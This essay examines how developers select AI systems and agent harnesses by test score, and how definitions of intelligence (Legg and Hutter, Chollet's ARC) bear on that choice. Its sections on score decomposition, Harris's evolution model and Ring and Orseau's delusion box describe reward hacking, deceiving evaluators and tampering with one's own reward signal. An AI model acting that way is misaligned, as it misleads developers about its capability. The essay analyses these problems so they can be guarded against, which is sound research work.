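# Defining intelligence to select the most capable AI systems without rewarding cheating

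## Choosing AI systems by test score

AI developers often improve a system by selection. They produce many versions, give each the same test, keep the ones that do best and derive the next versions from those. Computer scientists have bred programs this way since the 1960s and call the method evolutionary computation. It has recently spread to agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks such as repairing software. An agent that writes code can also write the next version of itself, which is why the method has spread to them.

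A developer who wants the most intelligent version of an AI system can't measure intelligence directly, so they have to use test results instead. A *candidate* is one of the AI systems, or versions of a system, that the developer is choosing among. Its *capability* is how well it would do the intended kind of task, including tasks that are not in the test. Its *selection score* is the number the developer uses to rank it and decide whether to keep it. Selecting by score yields capable systems only to the extent that scores reflect capability, and a candidate can raise its score in several ways without becoming more capable.

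### The selection loop

The loop has four steps:

1. The developer generates a population of candidates, either at random or by making different changes to one working system.
2. Each candidate attempts the tasks in the test. A *grader*, which can be a program, a model or a person, turns the candidate's output into a score.
3. The developer, or more often a program that follows a fixed rule, keeps some candidates and discards the rest.
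4. The survivors become parents. The developer's program changes them, or combines parts of several, to make new candidates.

The loop then repeats from the second step until improvement stops or the budget runs out. Some loops keep only the best candidate. Others keep an archive of old candidates and pick parents from it at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. *Selection pressure* is how strongly the selection rule favours high scores. Keeping the best 1 in 10,000 candidates applies far more pressure than keeping the best 1 in 10.

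The checkers program Blondie24 is a simple example of repeated selection by test score. Fogel describes how he and Kumar Chellapilla bred it in *Evolving Solutions that are Competitive with Humans* (2002), the abstract of a plenary lecture at a workshop of the US standards institute NIST. They started with neural networks that had random connection weights and rated checkers positions from the number, location and types of the pieces. They supplied no expert knowledge of the game. Each network played a series of games and received only a point total for the whole series, without results for individual games. A selection rule removed the low scorers, random changes to the weights produced new networks, and the cycle repeated. After 100 generations, the networks could compete with "Class B" players on the Internet. In a version whose inputs captured the two-dimensional layout of the board,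 the best network after 840 generations ranked in the top 500 of more than 120,000 people on a gaming site.

### Turing's experimenter and Fogel's complaint

The idea of selecting machines for intelligence goes back at least to Turing (1950), which also proposed the Turing test. Turing estimated that about sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years to write the program of an adult mind by hand, so he suggested writing a simpler program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect anyone to find a good "child machine" at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare the two. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it corresponding to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement taking the place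 of natural selection.

He hoped that this would be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for random mutations. If he can trace a weakness to its cause, he can probably think of a change that will fix it. Current agents work in much the same way, with a language model reading the record of failed attempts and proposing an edit.

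Turing also noted that such a judge, as the teacher of a learning machine, will often know very little about what happens inside the machine. If the teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed, roughly, the number of rewards and punishments given. He described learning as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher". A machine that satisfies the teacher has usually learned the lesson, but the procedure does not guarantee it.

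Turing did not specify how the experimenter should judge whether one machine is better than another. Fogel complained in 2002 that both early and modern AI efforts lacked a definition of the intelligence they sought and used the Turing test as a substitute. In that test, a computer tries to convince an interrogator, through typed answers, that it is the human player. Fogel objected that fooling an interrogator doesn't make a computer intelligent, just as it doesn't make a man a woman. He argued that relying on the test had narrowed the field to programs that compete with people in specialised areas. This work culminated in Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but which Fogel considered no more intelligent than a calculator.

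Fogel defines intelligence as the ability of a system to adapt its behaviour to meet its goals in a range of environments. He directed his complaint at AI in general and proposed evolution as the remedy, but the complaint also applies to his own showpiece, Blondie24. Its evolutionary loop selected programs by their points total at checkers, which is one goal in one environment. Such a score can select only for strong checkers play, and the loop produced a strong checkers player.

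### What developers select today

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). The symbol θ stands for the language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Σ stands for everything around the model: its prompts, memory, tools and the control logic that connects them. Ren and colleagues call Σ the scaffold, but engineers increasingly call it the *harness*.

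A loop can vary either the model's weights or the harness. New weights require training, which takes a lot of computation and changes the model's behaviour across all tasks at once. Changes to the harness are typically quicker and easier to undo, and people can read them. Recent work on self-rewriting agents therefore tends to freeze the model and select prompts, pieces of harness code or whole agents. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) dates the turn towards harnesses to 2026, and its candidates are the entire source code that runs the agent. *DarwinX* (2026) keeps a population of harnesses around a frozen model, scores them with each benchmark's own grader, and admits a variant only if it solves more tasks without failing any that were solved before. It reports an average gain of about 17 points over four benchmarks. AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel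 Machine, two agents that rewrite their own code, take a similar approach.

Some methods also update the model's weights. *Evo²* (2026) trains the model on harness edits and their outcomes, then uses the retrained model to guide the search for further edits.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, use the term "evaluate-and-select" for the common practice of using task results, or estimates of them, to choose which candidates or lineages to develop further. Testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N runs, so a wide search requires many runs. They warn that repeatedly optimising against a fixed test may also encourage adaptation to that test. Their alternative, ELITE, uses no task scores inside the loop. A language model makes several separate changes to the same parent, compares the resulting programs and writes one descendant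 that combines the compatible changes. Automatic checks establish only that the descendant runs properly. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, ELITE raised the success rate from 60.0% to 85.6%, compared with 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which selects on test results. This suggests that a loop can improve an agent substantially without selecting by score, at least in this setting. Measuring that improvement still required a test, and a developer choosing between ELITE's agent and a rival would still need scores to compare them.

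### Four parts of a selection score

Take a test with many tasks and a score in percentage points. The score then breaks into four parts:

*selection score = capability + test-specific skill + luck + gain from cheating*

*Capability* here means the average score that the candidate would earn honestly over the whole class of intended tasks. *Test-specific skill* is real skill that helps on this test but little elsewhere, such as familiarity with a software library that half the tasks happen to use. *Luck* is the difference between the candidate's score on this attempt and its average if it took the same test many times. Scores vary this way because a language model acts differently at each attempt. *Cheating* means raising the score without using the capability the developer means to measure, for instance by finding the answer key. Many authors call it reward hacking or specification gaming.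 Cheating here does not imply intention, so even a program produced by random mutation can cheat.

The sum holds by definition once the developer has specified the class of intended tasks, which is what a definition of intelligence is for. The practical difficulty is that the developer sees only the total.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) splits an observed score into only two parts, Ŷ(A) = Y(A) + ε, where A is the candidate, Y(A) is its expected score over repeated runs of the test, and ε is luck, which averages zero. The paper calls Y(A) the candidate's true quality, but Y(A) combines the other three parts, so a candidate that reliably exploits a faulty grader has a high Y(A).

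Four invented candidates show how far the total can mislead.

| Candidate | Capability | Test-specific skill | Luck | Gain from cheating | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 61 |
| B | 55 | 6 | +5 | 0 | 66 |
| C | 48 | 4 | +1 | 18 | 71 |
| D | 51 | 15 | −3 | 0 | 63 |

The candidates rank C, B, D, A by score but A, B, D, C by capability, so a loop that keeps the top scorer keeps the least capable candidate. Repeating the test many times and averaging would remove luck, but C would still lead with 70, followed by D at 66, A at 65 and B at 61. If the developer then closed the loophole that C exploits, C would drop to 52 and D would lead because it happens to suit these tasks. A would come first only if D's special advantage were also removed. A *held-out test*, which uses tasks or data that nobody used to build or guide the candidates, could do this if its tasks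 differed enough from the original ones.

### Why selecting is harder than testing

An ordinary test measures one finished system whose makers did not build it around the test. The system is as likely to be unlucky as lucky, and any cheating is incidental. A selection loop instead uses the test to compare many candidates, favours the highest scores even if they come from luck or cheating, and builds the next candidates from the winners.

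Trying many candidates is a search for anything that raises the score. A shortcut that works on most tasks is much easier to distinguish from noise than a modest gain in skill. Zeng and colleagues studied loops that rewrite prompts, skills, memories and harnesses around frozen models. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, common selection rules picked the better of two candidates about half the time, no better than chance. On some other benchmarks, the same kind of loop had produced gains of 10 to 40 points. To audit the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks, they added to the original agent only the one-sentence instruction that seemed most responsible. Across 27 pairs of model and benchmark, this recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The instruction typically suited a quirk of the evaluation, such as a grader that credits only one answer format. After they fixed the evaluations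 that allowed shortcuts, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

The audit targeted the largest gains, where shortcuts are most likely, so it does not show that all improvement by selection is spurious. *DarwinX* reports that its Terminal-Bench 2.1 harness also worked, unchanged, on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests some real capability. Still, the audit's findings are a clear example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once someone selects or optimises for it.

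A developer who builds the next candidates from the winners can also pass on the winners' cheating. Suppose that the developer in the example keeps the best two of the four, C and B, and makes exact copies of them. C and B scored 68.5 on average, but 3 points of that were luck, which the copies do not inherit, so the copies should average about 65.5 on the next test. This is the *winner's curse*: the best-scoring candidate's score tends to overstate its capability, because the winner was partly lucky. The copies do inherit the other parts of the score, so average capability falls from 54 in the original population to 51.5, while the average gain from cheating doubles from 4.5 to 9.

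Evolutionary biology has a general formula for such changes, the Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, takes as a starting point:

*change in the average of z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + average change in z from selected parent to offspring*

Here z is any measurable trait, f is a candidate's fitness, or the number of offspring it gets, and f̄ is the population's average fitness. The covariance, Cov, is positive when candidates with more of the trait get more offspring. In the example, C and B have fitness 1 and the others have fitness 0. The covariance term is therefore +4.5 points for the gain from cheating and −2.5 for capability. These equal the changes above because the last term is zero for both traits when copying is perfect. Any trait, honest or dishonest, spreads if it is associated with high fitness and survives the copying.

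Harris models the long run, in which AI systems design their own successors and humans decide which successors get computing resources. In his model, fitness is the sum of one part that comes from capability and another that comes from deceiving human evaluators, and the two can vary independently. If fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of exact copies, average capability and average deception both rise to their highest reachable values. These assumptions are strong, and the programs in the model don't merge code or react to one another. Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated tests, which would remove the selection for deceiving people specifically, though he grants that reward hacking could continue.

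## Intelligence as average reward across environments

The broadest definition of intelligence that a selection score could be based on covers every task a computer could simulate. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into a single one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed it as a formula. Nobody can compute the formula exactly, but a developer could treat it as the ideal score and judge practical tests by how closely they approximate it.

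### The formula

The formula describes an agent that takes turns with an environment. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The agent then sees the coins and receives a reward if it guessed correctly. Always guessing "one" wins half the rounds if the coins are fair, but an agent that keeps a tally of the results can do better if the coins are biased.

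The *universal intelligence* of an agent is

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E*

- π is the agent, a rule that takes the history of the interaction so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment. It includes the goal, because it determines when rewards arrive.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can simulate, including those with chance events, provided that the rewards never add up to more than 1.
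- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while an irregular string of the same length generally has no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

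Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition also needs a fixed *reference machine*, a universal computer on which all the programs run.

Legg and Hutter work out how the formula ranks some simple agents. One that acts at random comes near the bottom. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and the program fails in almost all others, even trivial ones. An agent that only records which actions have led to reward after which observations beats Deep Blue. Remembering two steps instead of one raises the score, and so does planning two steps ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. It calculates expected reward across every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest value.

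### Why the environments need unequal weights

E contains infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. If that weight were above zero, the weights would add up to infinity, and if it were zero, every agent would score zero.

Equal weights would be useless even for a finite set of problems if the set contained every possible problem of its kind. The *no-free-lunch theorems* of Wolpert and Macready (1997) show that no method beats another when performance is averaged evenly over all such problems. Suppose an agent sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to predict the third. Each two-bit opening continues with 0 in one of the eight possible sequences and with 1 in another, so any prediction rule is right for exactly four of the eight. A rule that continues obvious patterns scores 50%, and so does a rule that always predicts the opposite. A tester can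 prefer the first rule only by treating some sequences as more likely or more important than others.

Some critics argue from these theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which their measure does not use. This is correct, but it means that the choice of weights is crucial.

Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. If an intelligence test question is to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents that prefer the simpler rule do better on average.

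An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which can differ from how hard it is to do well there. For example, a complex environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

### An example with three environments

Suppose that there are only three environments and two agents.

| Environment | K | Weight | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
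| 2 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.03125 × 0.2 = 0.256, and B scores 0.278 by the same calculation. B leads only narrowly, despite doing much better in two of the three environments, because the first environment has more than half of the total weight.

Now suppose the tester switches to another reference machine, on which the shortest programs for the three environments are 1, 4 and 5 bits long. The weights become 0.5, 0.0625 and 0.03125. A now scores 0.469 and B 0.378, so a developer who keeps the top scorer would keep A. Neither agent has changed, and no program length has changed by more than one bit.

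### Dependence on the reference machine

Computer scientists often ignore the choice of reference machine because it changes K by no more than a constant. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the shortest program on one machine is never longer than the shortest on the other plus the translator. But adding a constant to K divides an environment's weight by a constant factor. A 10-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to about 1,000, and the change can differ between environments.

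Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later proved how large the effect can be when the machines need not be simple. It uses a slightly different version of the measure, which limits total reward by giving later rewards less weight.

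Their main construction starts from any behaviour a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing. They add an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows this behaviour but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight. On that machine, doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. An AIXI designed for that machine will also do nothing, as long as it expects some reward from it, and can therefore score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine.

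A simpler example puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment where the first action leads to either full reward forever or none. Every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever it does afterwards.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine that testers could use instead. One proposal was to favour machines that other machines can simulate with short programs, but the calculation has no solution. Another is to require short translators to and from some standard machine, but choosing the standard machine raises the same problem.

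This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single objective scale of intelligence. It matters less to a developer choosing among coding agents, who has good reason to give more weight to environments that resemble programming work. But the theory does not supply those weights, and developers with different purposes can reasonably rank the same candidates differently.

### The weight of very simple environments

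Alexander (2019) objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. He points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those with 100 bits or fewer. Halving the weight for each extra bit doesn't alone establish that dependence, because there are also more long programs than short ones. The share of the total weight that falls below a given length depends on the reference machine. Still, any single complex environment, including those that developers care about, has almost no effect on the score.

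*On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) adds that a very simple program can beat the smartest human at many simple tasks. A score dominated by such tasks would rank the program above the human. An experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2011) provides some evidence for this. Humans and a basic learning algorithm faced small environments with three to nine states and random connections between them, and the humans did no better than the algorithm.

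A tester could exclude environments below some minimum complexity, but the cut-off would be arbitrary. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also suggest defining intelligence as the highest level of complexity at which a system still does significantly better than chance. Success in simple environments then cannot make up for failure in complex ones.

They also object that randomly generated environments rarely contain other agents, since they believe that intelligence evolved largely through dealing with others. They therefore define a "Darwin-Wallace distribution", which gives more weight to environments populated by adaptable agents. It describes a simulated population in which agents with low average rewards are more likely to die and new ones replace them. The environment also changes at random, so an agent that suits only one environment tends not to last. This distribution is not computable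 either. As an approximation, they propose testing agents together and using those with the best results to populate the next, harder test. The quality of each test then depends on how well the previous test selected agents.

Alexander avoids numerical weights by treating the environments as voters, each of which votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that any rule for combining the votes that meets two apparently reasonable conditions always follows the same voter. With infinitely many, other rules exist, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can write one down explicitly, so a developer cannot use them to choose between two candidates.

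### Incomputability

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test serve different purposes, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, but in practice they can check only for particular regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a plainly regular sequence that passes them all. Similarly, if a developer defines intelligence as passing a fixed test, someone could build a system that passes the test without being intelligent.

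The reply defends the definition, but a developer still needs a test. One option is to replace K with a computable measure that also includes a program's running time, such as Levin's Kt complexity. The calculation can still be enormous. For the C-test, an earlier test of this kind, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running over 2 trillion programs.

### Legg and Veness's sampled test

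Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, found a way to avoid calculating complexity. They generate environments by writing random programs. If each bit of a program is a coin toss, a program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs automatically appear more often. A plain average over the sampled programs then approximates the weighted sum. They call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, and calculate it as follows:

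1. They choose a reference machine, a tiny programming language called BF with eight instructions, and add an instruction that produces random symbols.
2. They generate a program at random. They discard it if it never reads the agent's actions, never produces output, or takes more than 1,000 computing steps in one turn.
3. The agent interacts with the program for a fixed number of turns. In each turn, the program's first output symbol is the reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and the next is the observation.
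4. The agent faces the same program again with all rewards reversed in sign. An agent that acts at random therefore scores zero on average.
5. They repeat this for many programs, usually 10,000, and average the total rewards.

They tested six agents. Random chooses actions at random, ignoring its observations and rewards. Freq tracks the average reward of each action but ignores its observations. Q(0) and Q(λ) are standard learning algorithms that estimate the long-term reward of each action in each situation. HLQ(λ) is a version that adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI, the most sophisticated, approximates AIXI by learning a model of its environment and simulating possible futures.

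With 100,000 turns per environment, the scores rose in that order, from Random to MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per turn also raised its score. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapping the positions of the reward and the observation did not qualitatively change the results.

When Legg and Veness shortened the test, MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because it learns slowly, while the other agents kept their order. A developer who used short trials to save money could therefore have discarded the agent that was best in the long run. Legg and Veness tried to modify MC-AIXI to score well on short runs too, but failed.

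Trivial environments do not completely dominate the score, at least on this machine. Programs of 10 symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of the sample, but a significant share had 20 or more, and by about 30 symbols many environments looked incomprehensible to the researchers.

The evidence that AIQ measures intelligence is modest. AIQ ranked a handful of agents in the order their designers intuitively expected, but the researchers tried only one reference machine and acknowledge that others need testing. To choose between two versions of one agent, they recommend running both on the same sampled programs, so that neither benefits from an easier set.

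### Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test

A fixed sample wastes time on environments that are far too easy or too hard for the agent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test that adapts to the agent. They call it an *anytime* test because the tester can stop whenever time runs out and still have a score. The score becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. They wanted the test to work for any system, biological or artificial, at any speed and any level of ability.

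The test needs a computable measure of complexity to grade the environments. It adjusts the complexity of the environments it presents to the level the examinee has shown so far, so only strong agents reach the complex ones. It also varies the time allowed, since a slow examinee may need longer to show its ability. Complex environments count for more than they do in Legg and Hutter's measure, which partly answers the objection about simple ones.

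Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also restrict which environments may appear, so that a few short trials give a reliable score. An environment must distinguish between better and worse agents, which excludes any that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. It must respond to actions immediately. Its expected score must also be balanced, so that an agent gains no advantage just from being placed in an environment with high rewards.

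A tester can measure a narrower ability by limiting the test to one class of environments. For example, if actions affect the rewards but not the observations, the test measures sequence prediction but not planning. A developer who wants a system for particular tasks could choose environments that match those tasks.

### Does the definition exclude cheating?

A tester who uses a single environment may select an agent that just replays a fixed sequence of actions. Alexander proves that in any deterministic environment, one without chance events, an agent that ignores all its observations and rewards can match any other agent by repeating the other agent's actions. Using many environments prevents this trick but does not rule out memorisation. Leike and Hutter show that a finite table of responses can come as close as one likes to the score of any agent, even AIXI. The table lists what that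 agent would do after every possible history up to a length beyond which rewards barely affect the score.

If a gigantic lookup table succeeded across a vast range of environments, Legg and Hutter would call it intelligent, because they care only about how well a system works. François Chollet rejects this view and defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. A table made for a small sample of environments differs from the gigantic one even by Legg and Hutter's definition, because it would probably fail in the rest of E.

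The formula counts reward however the agent obtains it. This is consistent because each environment defines its goal through its rewards, so there is no separate intention for an agent to violate. Cheating becomes possible when a developer uses an environment to represent some other goal, such as working software, and the rewards don't match that goal. The formula then counts the reward gained by cheating as capability.

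*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies an extreme case, in which the agent can control its own reward signal. The paper places a "delusion box" between the agent and the environment where the real task takes place. Everything the agent observes, including its reward, passes through the box. At first the box changes nothing, but with each action the agent can also send the box a program that rewrites the signals.

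An agent that maximises reward will program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does so once it is sufficiently confident that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from the task without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P, because it pays 1 if the box is real. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent could earn the full reward whenever the box does not exist. The first amount exceeds the second when

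*P > 1 / (2 − r̄)*

If the agent expects 0.5 from honest work, it will use the box by the time P passes about 0.67. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. Doing well at the task can delay the switch, but for any r̄ below 1, the agent will switch once it is confident enough in the box. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument about AIXI earlier, according to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*.

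Suppose that the second environment in the three-environment example contains a delusion box and that A finds it. On the first reference machine, A's reward in that environment rises from 0.2 to 1 and its total rises from 0.256 to 0.356, above B's 0.278. If A also stops doing the task there, its total without the delusion box's reward falls to 0.231, so the developer would keep A even though it had become less useful.

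Ring and Orseau consider three other kinds of agent. One that seeks a goal defined by its observations will use the box to fake those observations, and one that seeks to predict its observations will use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing new about the world from signals it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version of the agent and expect a learning version to behave similarly. Rewarding knowledge would not solve the developer's problem, though, since an agent can learn a lot about a piece of software without repairing it.

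Legg and Hutter anticipated this difficulty, writing that their framework would become meaningless if the agent had complete control over its rewards. They suggested a more accurate version in which a separate goal system interprets the state of the environment and issues the rewards. Bill Hibbard's model-based utility functions (2012) apply a similar idea within the agent, which values the state of the world according to its own model rather than the signal it receives. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. A tester cannot assume that every candidate is designed this way, but can score the state of the inner environment directly if the candidate cannot alter that measurement too.

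## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Legg and Hutter's measure scores how well an agent performs, regardless of how it gained its ability. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected to this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task the developer knows in advance reveals little about a system's intelligence, because the developer can program the solution in or train the system on so many examples that the test holds few surprises. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run his tests, adds that skill produced this way masks how well the system itself generalises, meaning how well it handles problems that neither it nor its developers have met before.

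Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people speak Portuguese equally well, but one grew up speaking Spanish and took lessons for ten years, while the other spoke only Korean and needed one year. Most people would call the Korean speaker the better language learner.

### Skill per unit of preparation

In simplified form, the formula is

*intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]*

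Chollet defines the last three quantities in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. The yardstick is the shortest program that solves the task.

- *Skill* is the level of performance the candidate reaches.
- *Priors* are the share of the solution's information that the candidate already had before it began to learn the task.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information the candidate receives while learning, as a fraction of the same total. A slow learner has a higher figure because it needs the same lesson several times.
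- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that goes beyond the best solution to the practice material. It is 0 if the candidate can pass by repeating what worked in practice.

The full version also gives tasks different weights and averages over the different courses of training a candidate might have had.

Take two coding agents that both repair 80% of the faults in programs written in a new language. Agent A knows programming in general and has read a short manual. Agent B's developer trained it on thousands of programs in a nearly identical language. With invented values, the formula gives:

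| Agent | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

B had twice as much preparation, which alone would halve its result to 0.5. The rest of the gap exists because B's practice was so similar to the test. A loop that ranks candidates by final score would rank the two equally, even though A is the better choice if the next job involves another unfamiliar language. But a developer who needs repairs only in this language has no reason to prefer A.

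Dividing by preparation can also give a weak agent a high score. A third agent that repairs only 20% of the faults, with priors and experience adding up to 0.05 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, would score 2.0, twice agent A's score. Chollet's full formula avoids this by fixing the skill level a candidate must reach on each task. A developer who selects for efficiency needs a similar minimum skill level.

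*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency in learning new skills, but says it is hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. This weaker claim is enough reason to select for efficient learning if the developer expects the chosen system to meet unfamiliar work.

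### Why the denominator is hard to measure

Nobody can calculate priors and experience exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. For a language model trained on much of the internet, even a rough estimate is difficult. Its developer may not publish the training data, and a full list of the documents would still not show how much they contributed to a given solution. A puzzle that looks new to the tester may resemble thousands in the training data.

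Everything a model absorbed from the internet counts as priors if the tester starts counting after training, but most of it counts as experience if the tester starts before training. The total of priors and experience has to include it either way, but in practice testers often measure only what happens during the test.

The problem is smaller in a loop that freezes the model and rewrites the harness. All the candidates share the model's training, so differences in their preparation come from the harness and the tasks that earlier versions attempted. The developer can record both, but judging how relevant they were is still hard.

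### What the ARC tests hold fixed

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to make the comparison fairer. Each task has its own rule, illustrated by only a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules rely on ideas that people acquire early in life, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so specialised knowledge should help little. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but has harder tasks.

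These restrictions limit the knowledge a task requires and the experience the test supplies, but they cannot limit a model's training before the test. A developer can generate large numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on them, and the public tasks can end up in training data by accident. By late 2025, some models were using ARC's standard mapping of numbers to colours in their reasoning even though the prompt had not mentioned it, which suggests that they had seen ARC data in training.

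ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules, controls and goal by acting. *Schema* (2026) divides the test's 135 games into 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for evaluations by the organisers and 55 private games for competitions. Each game has several levels that recombine its mechanics into harder puzzles.

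### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 lets the player gather as much experience as it needs, within limits, but charges for it by counting actions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed the hope that this would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between humans and AI. *VISTA* (2026) gives the scoring rule. For each completed level,

*level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)*

where *a* is the agent's number of actions and *h* is the upper-median number among first-time human players who completed that level. An unfinished level scores zero. Squaring the ratio makes trial and error expensive: an agent that takes 100 actions where humans take 10 gets 1%.

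The game score is an average of the level scores, with level 1 given weight 1, level 2 weight 2 and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed, so speed on one level can make up for slowness on another but not for an unfinished level. Suppose a game has four levels, and an agent matches the human action count on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and never finishes level 4. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 45%. If it had earned the maximum of 1.15 on all three completed levels, the average would be 69%, but the cap would reduce this to 60%.

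Scoring efficiency affects which candidates win. The agent that won a 2025 competition on an early version of the games, StochasticGoose, relied on brute force and concentrated on actions that changed the picture. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. Its performance collapsed once the organisers began to score action efficiency.

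However, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) states that the score counts only actions in the game and does not penalize reasoning time or computation outside it. The score therefore measures how much experience a candidate needs inside the game, but not its training or the cost of its computation. A run by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost $26,098 on the semi-private games, or about $475 for each of the 55. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the basic payment to human participants at about $12.78 per attempted game. A developer with a limited budget would have to add cost to the selection score.

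### The record so far

On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. That December, ARC Prize reported that the best entry in its annual competition had reached 24% at $0.20 per task. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. That September, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra had scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

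The competition entries caught up too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize released on December 4, puts the new winner at 91.25% and three other teams above 85%. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard without a large language model's knowledge of the internet, so at least some of the tasks don't require that knowledge.

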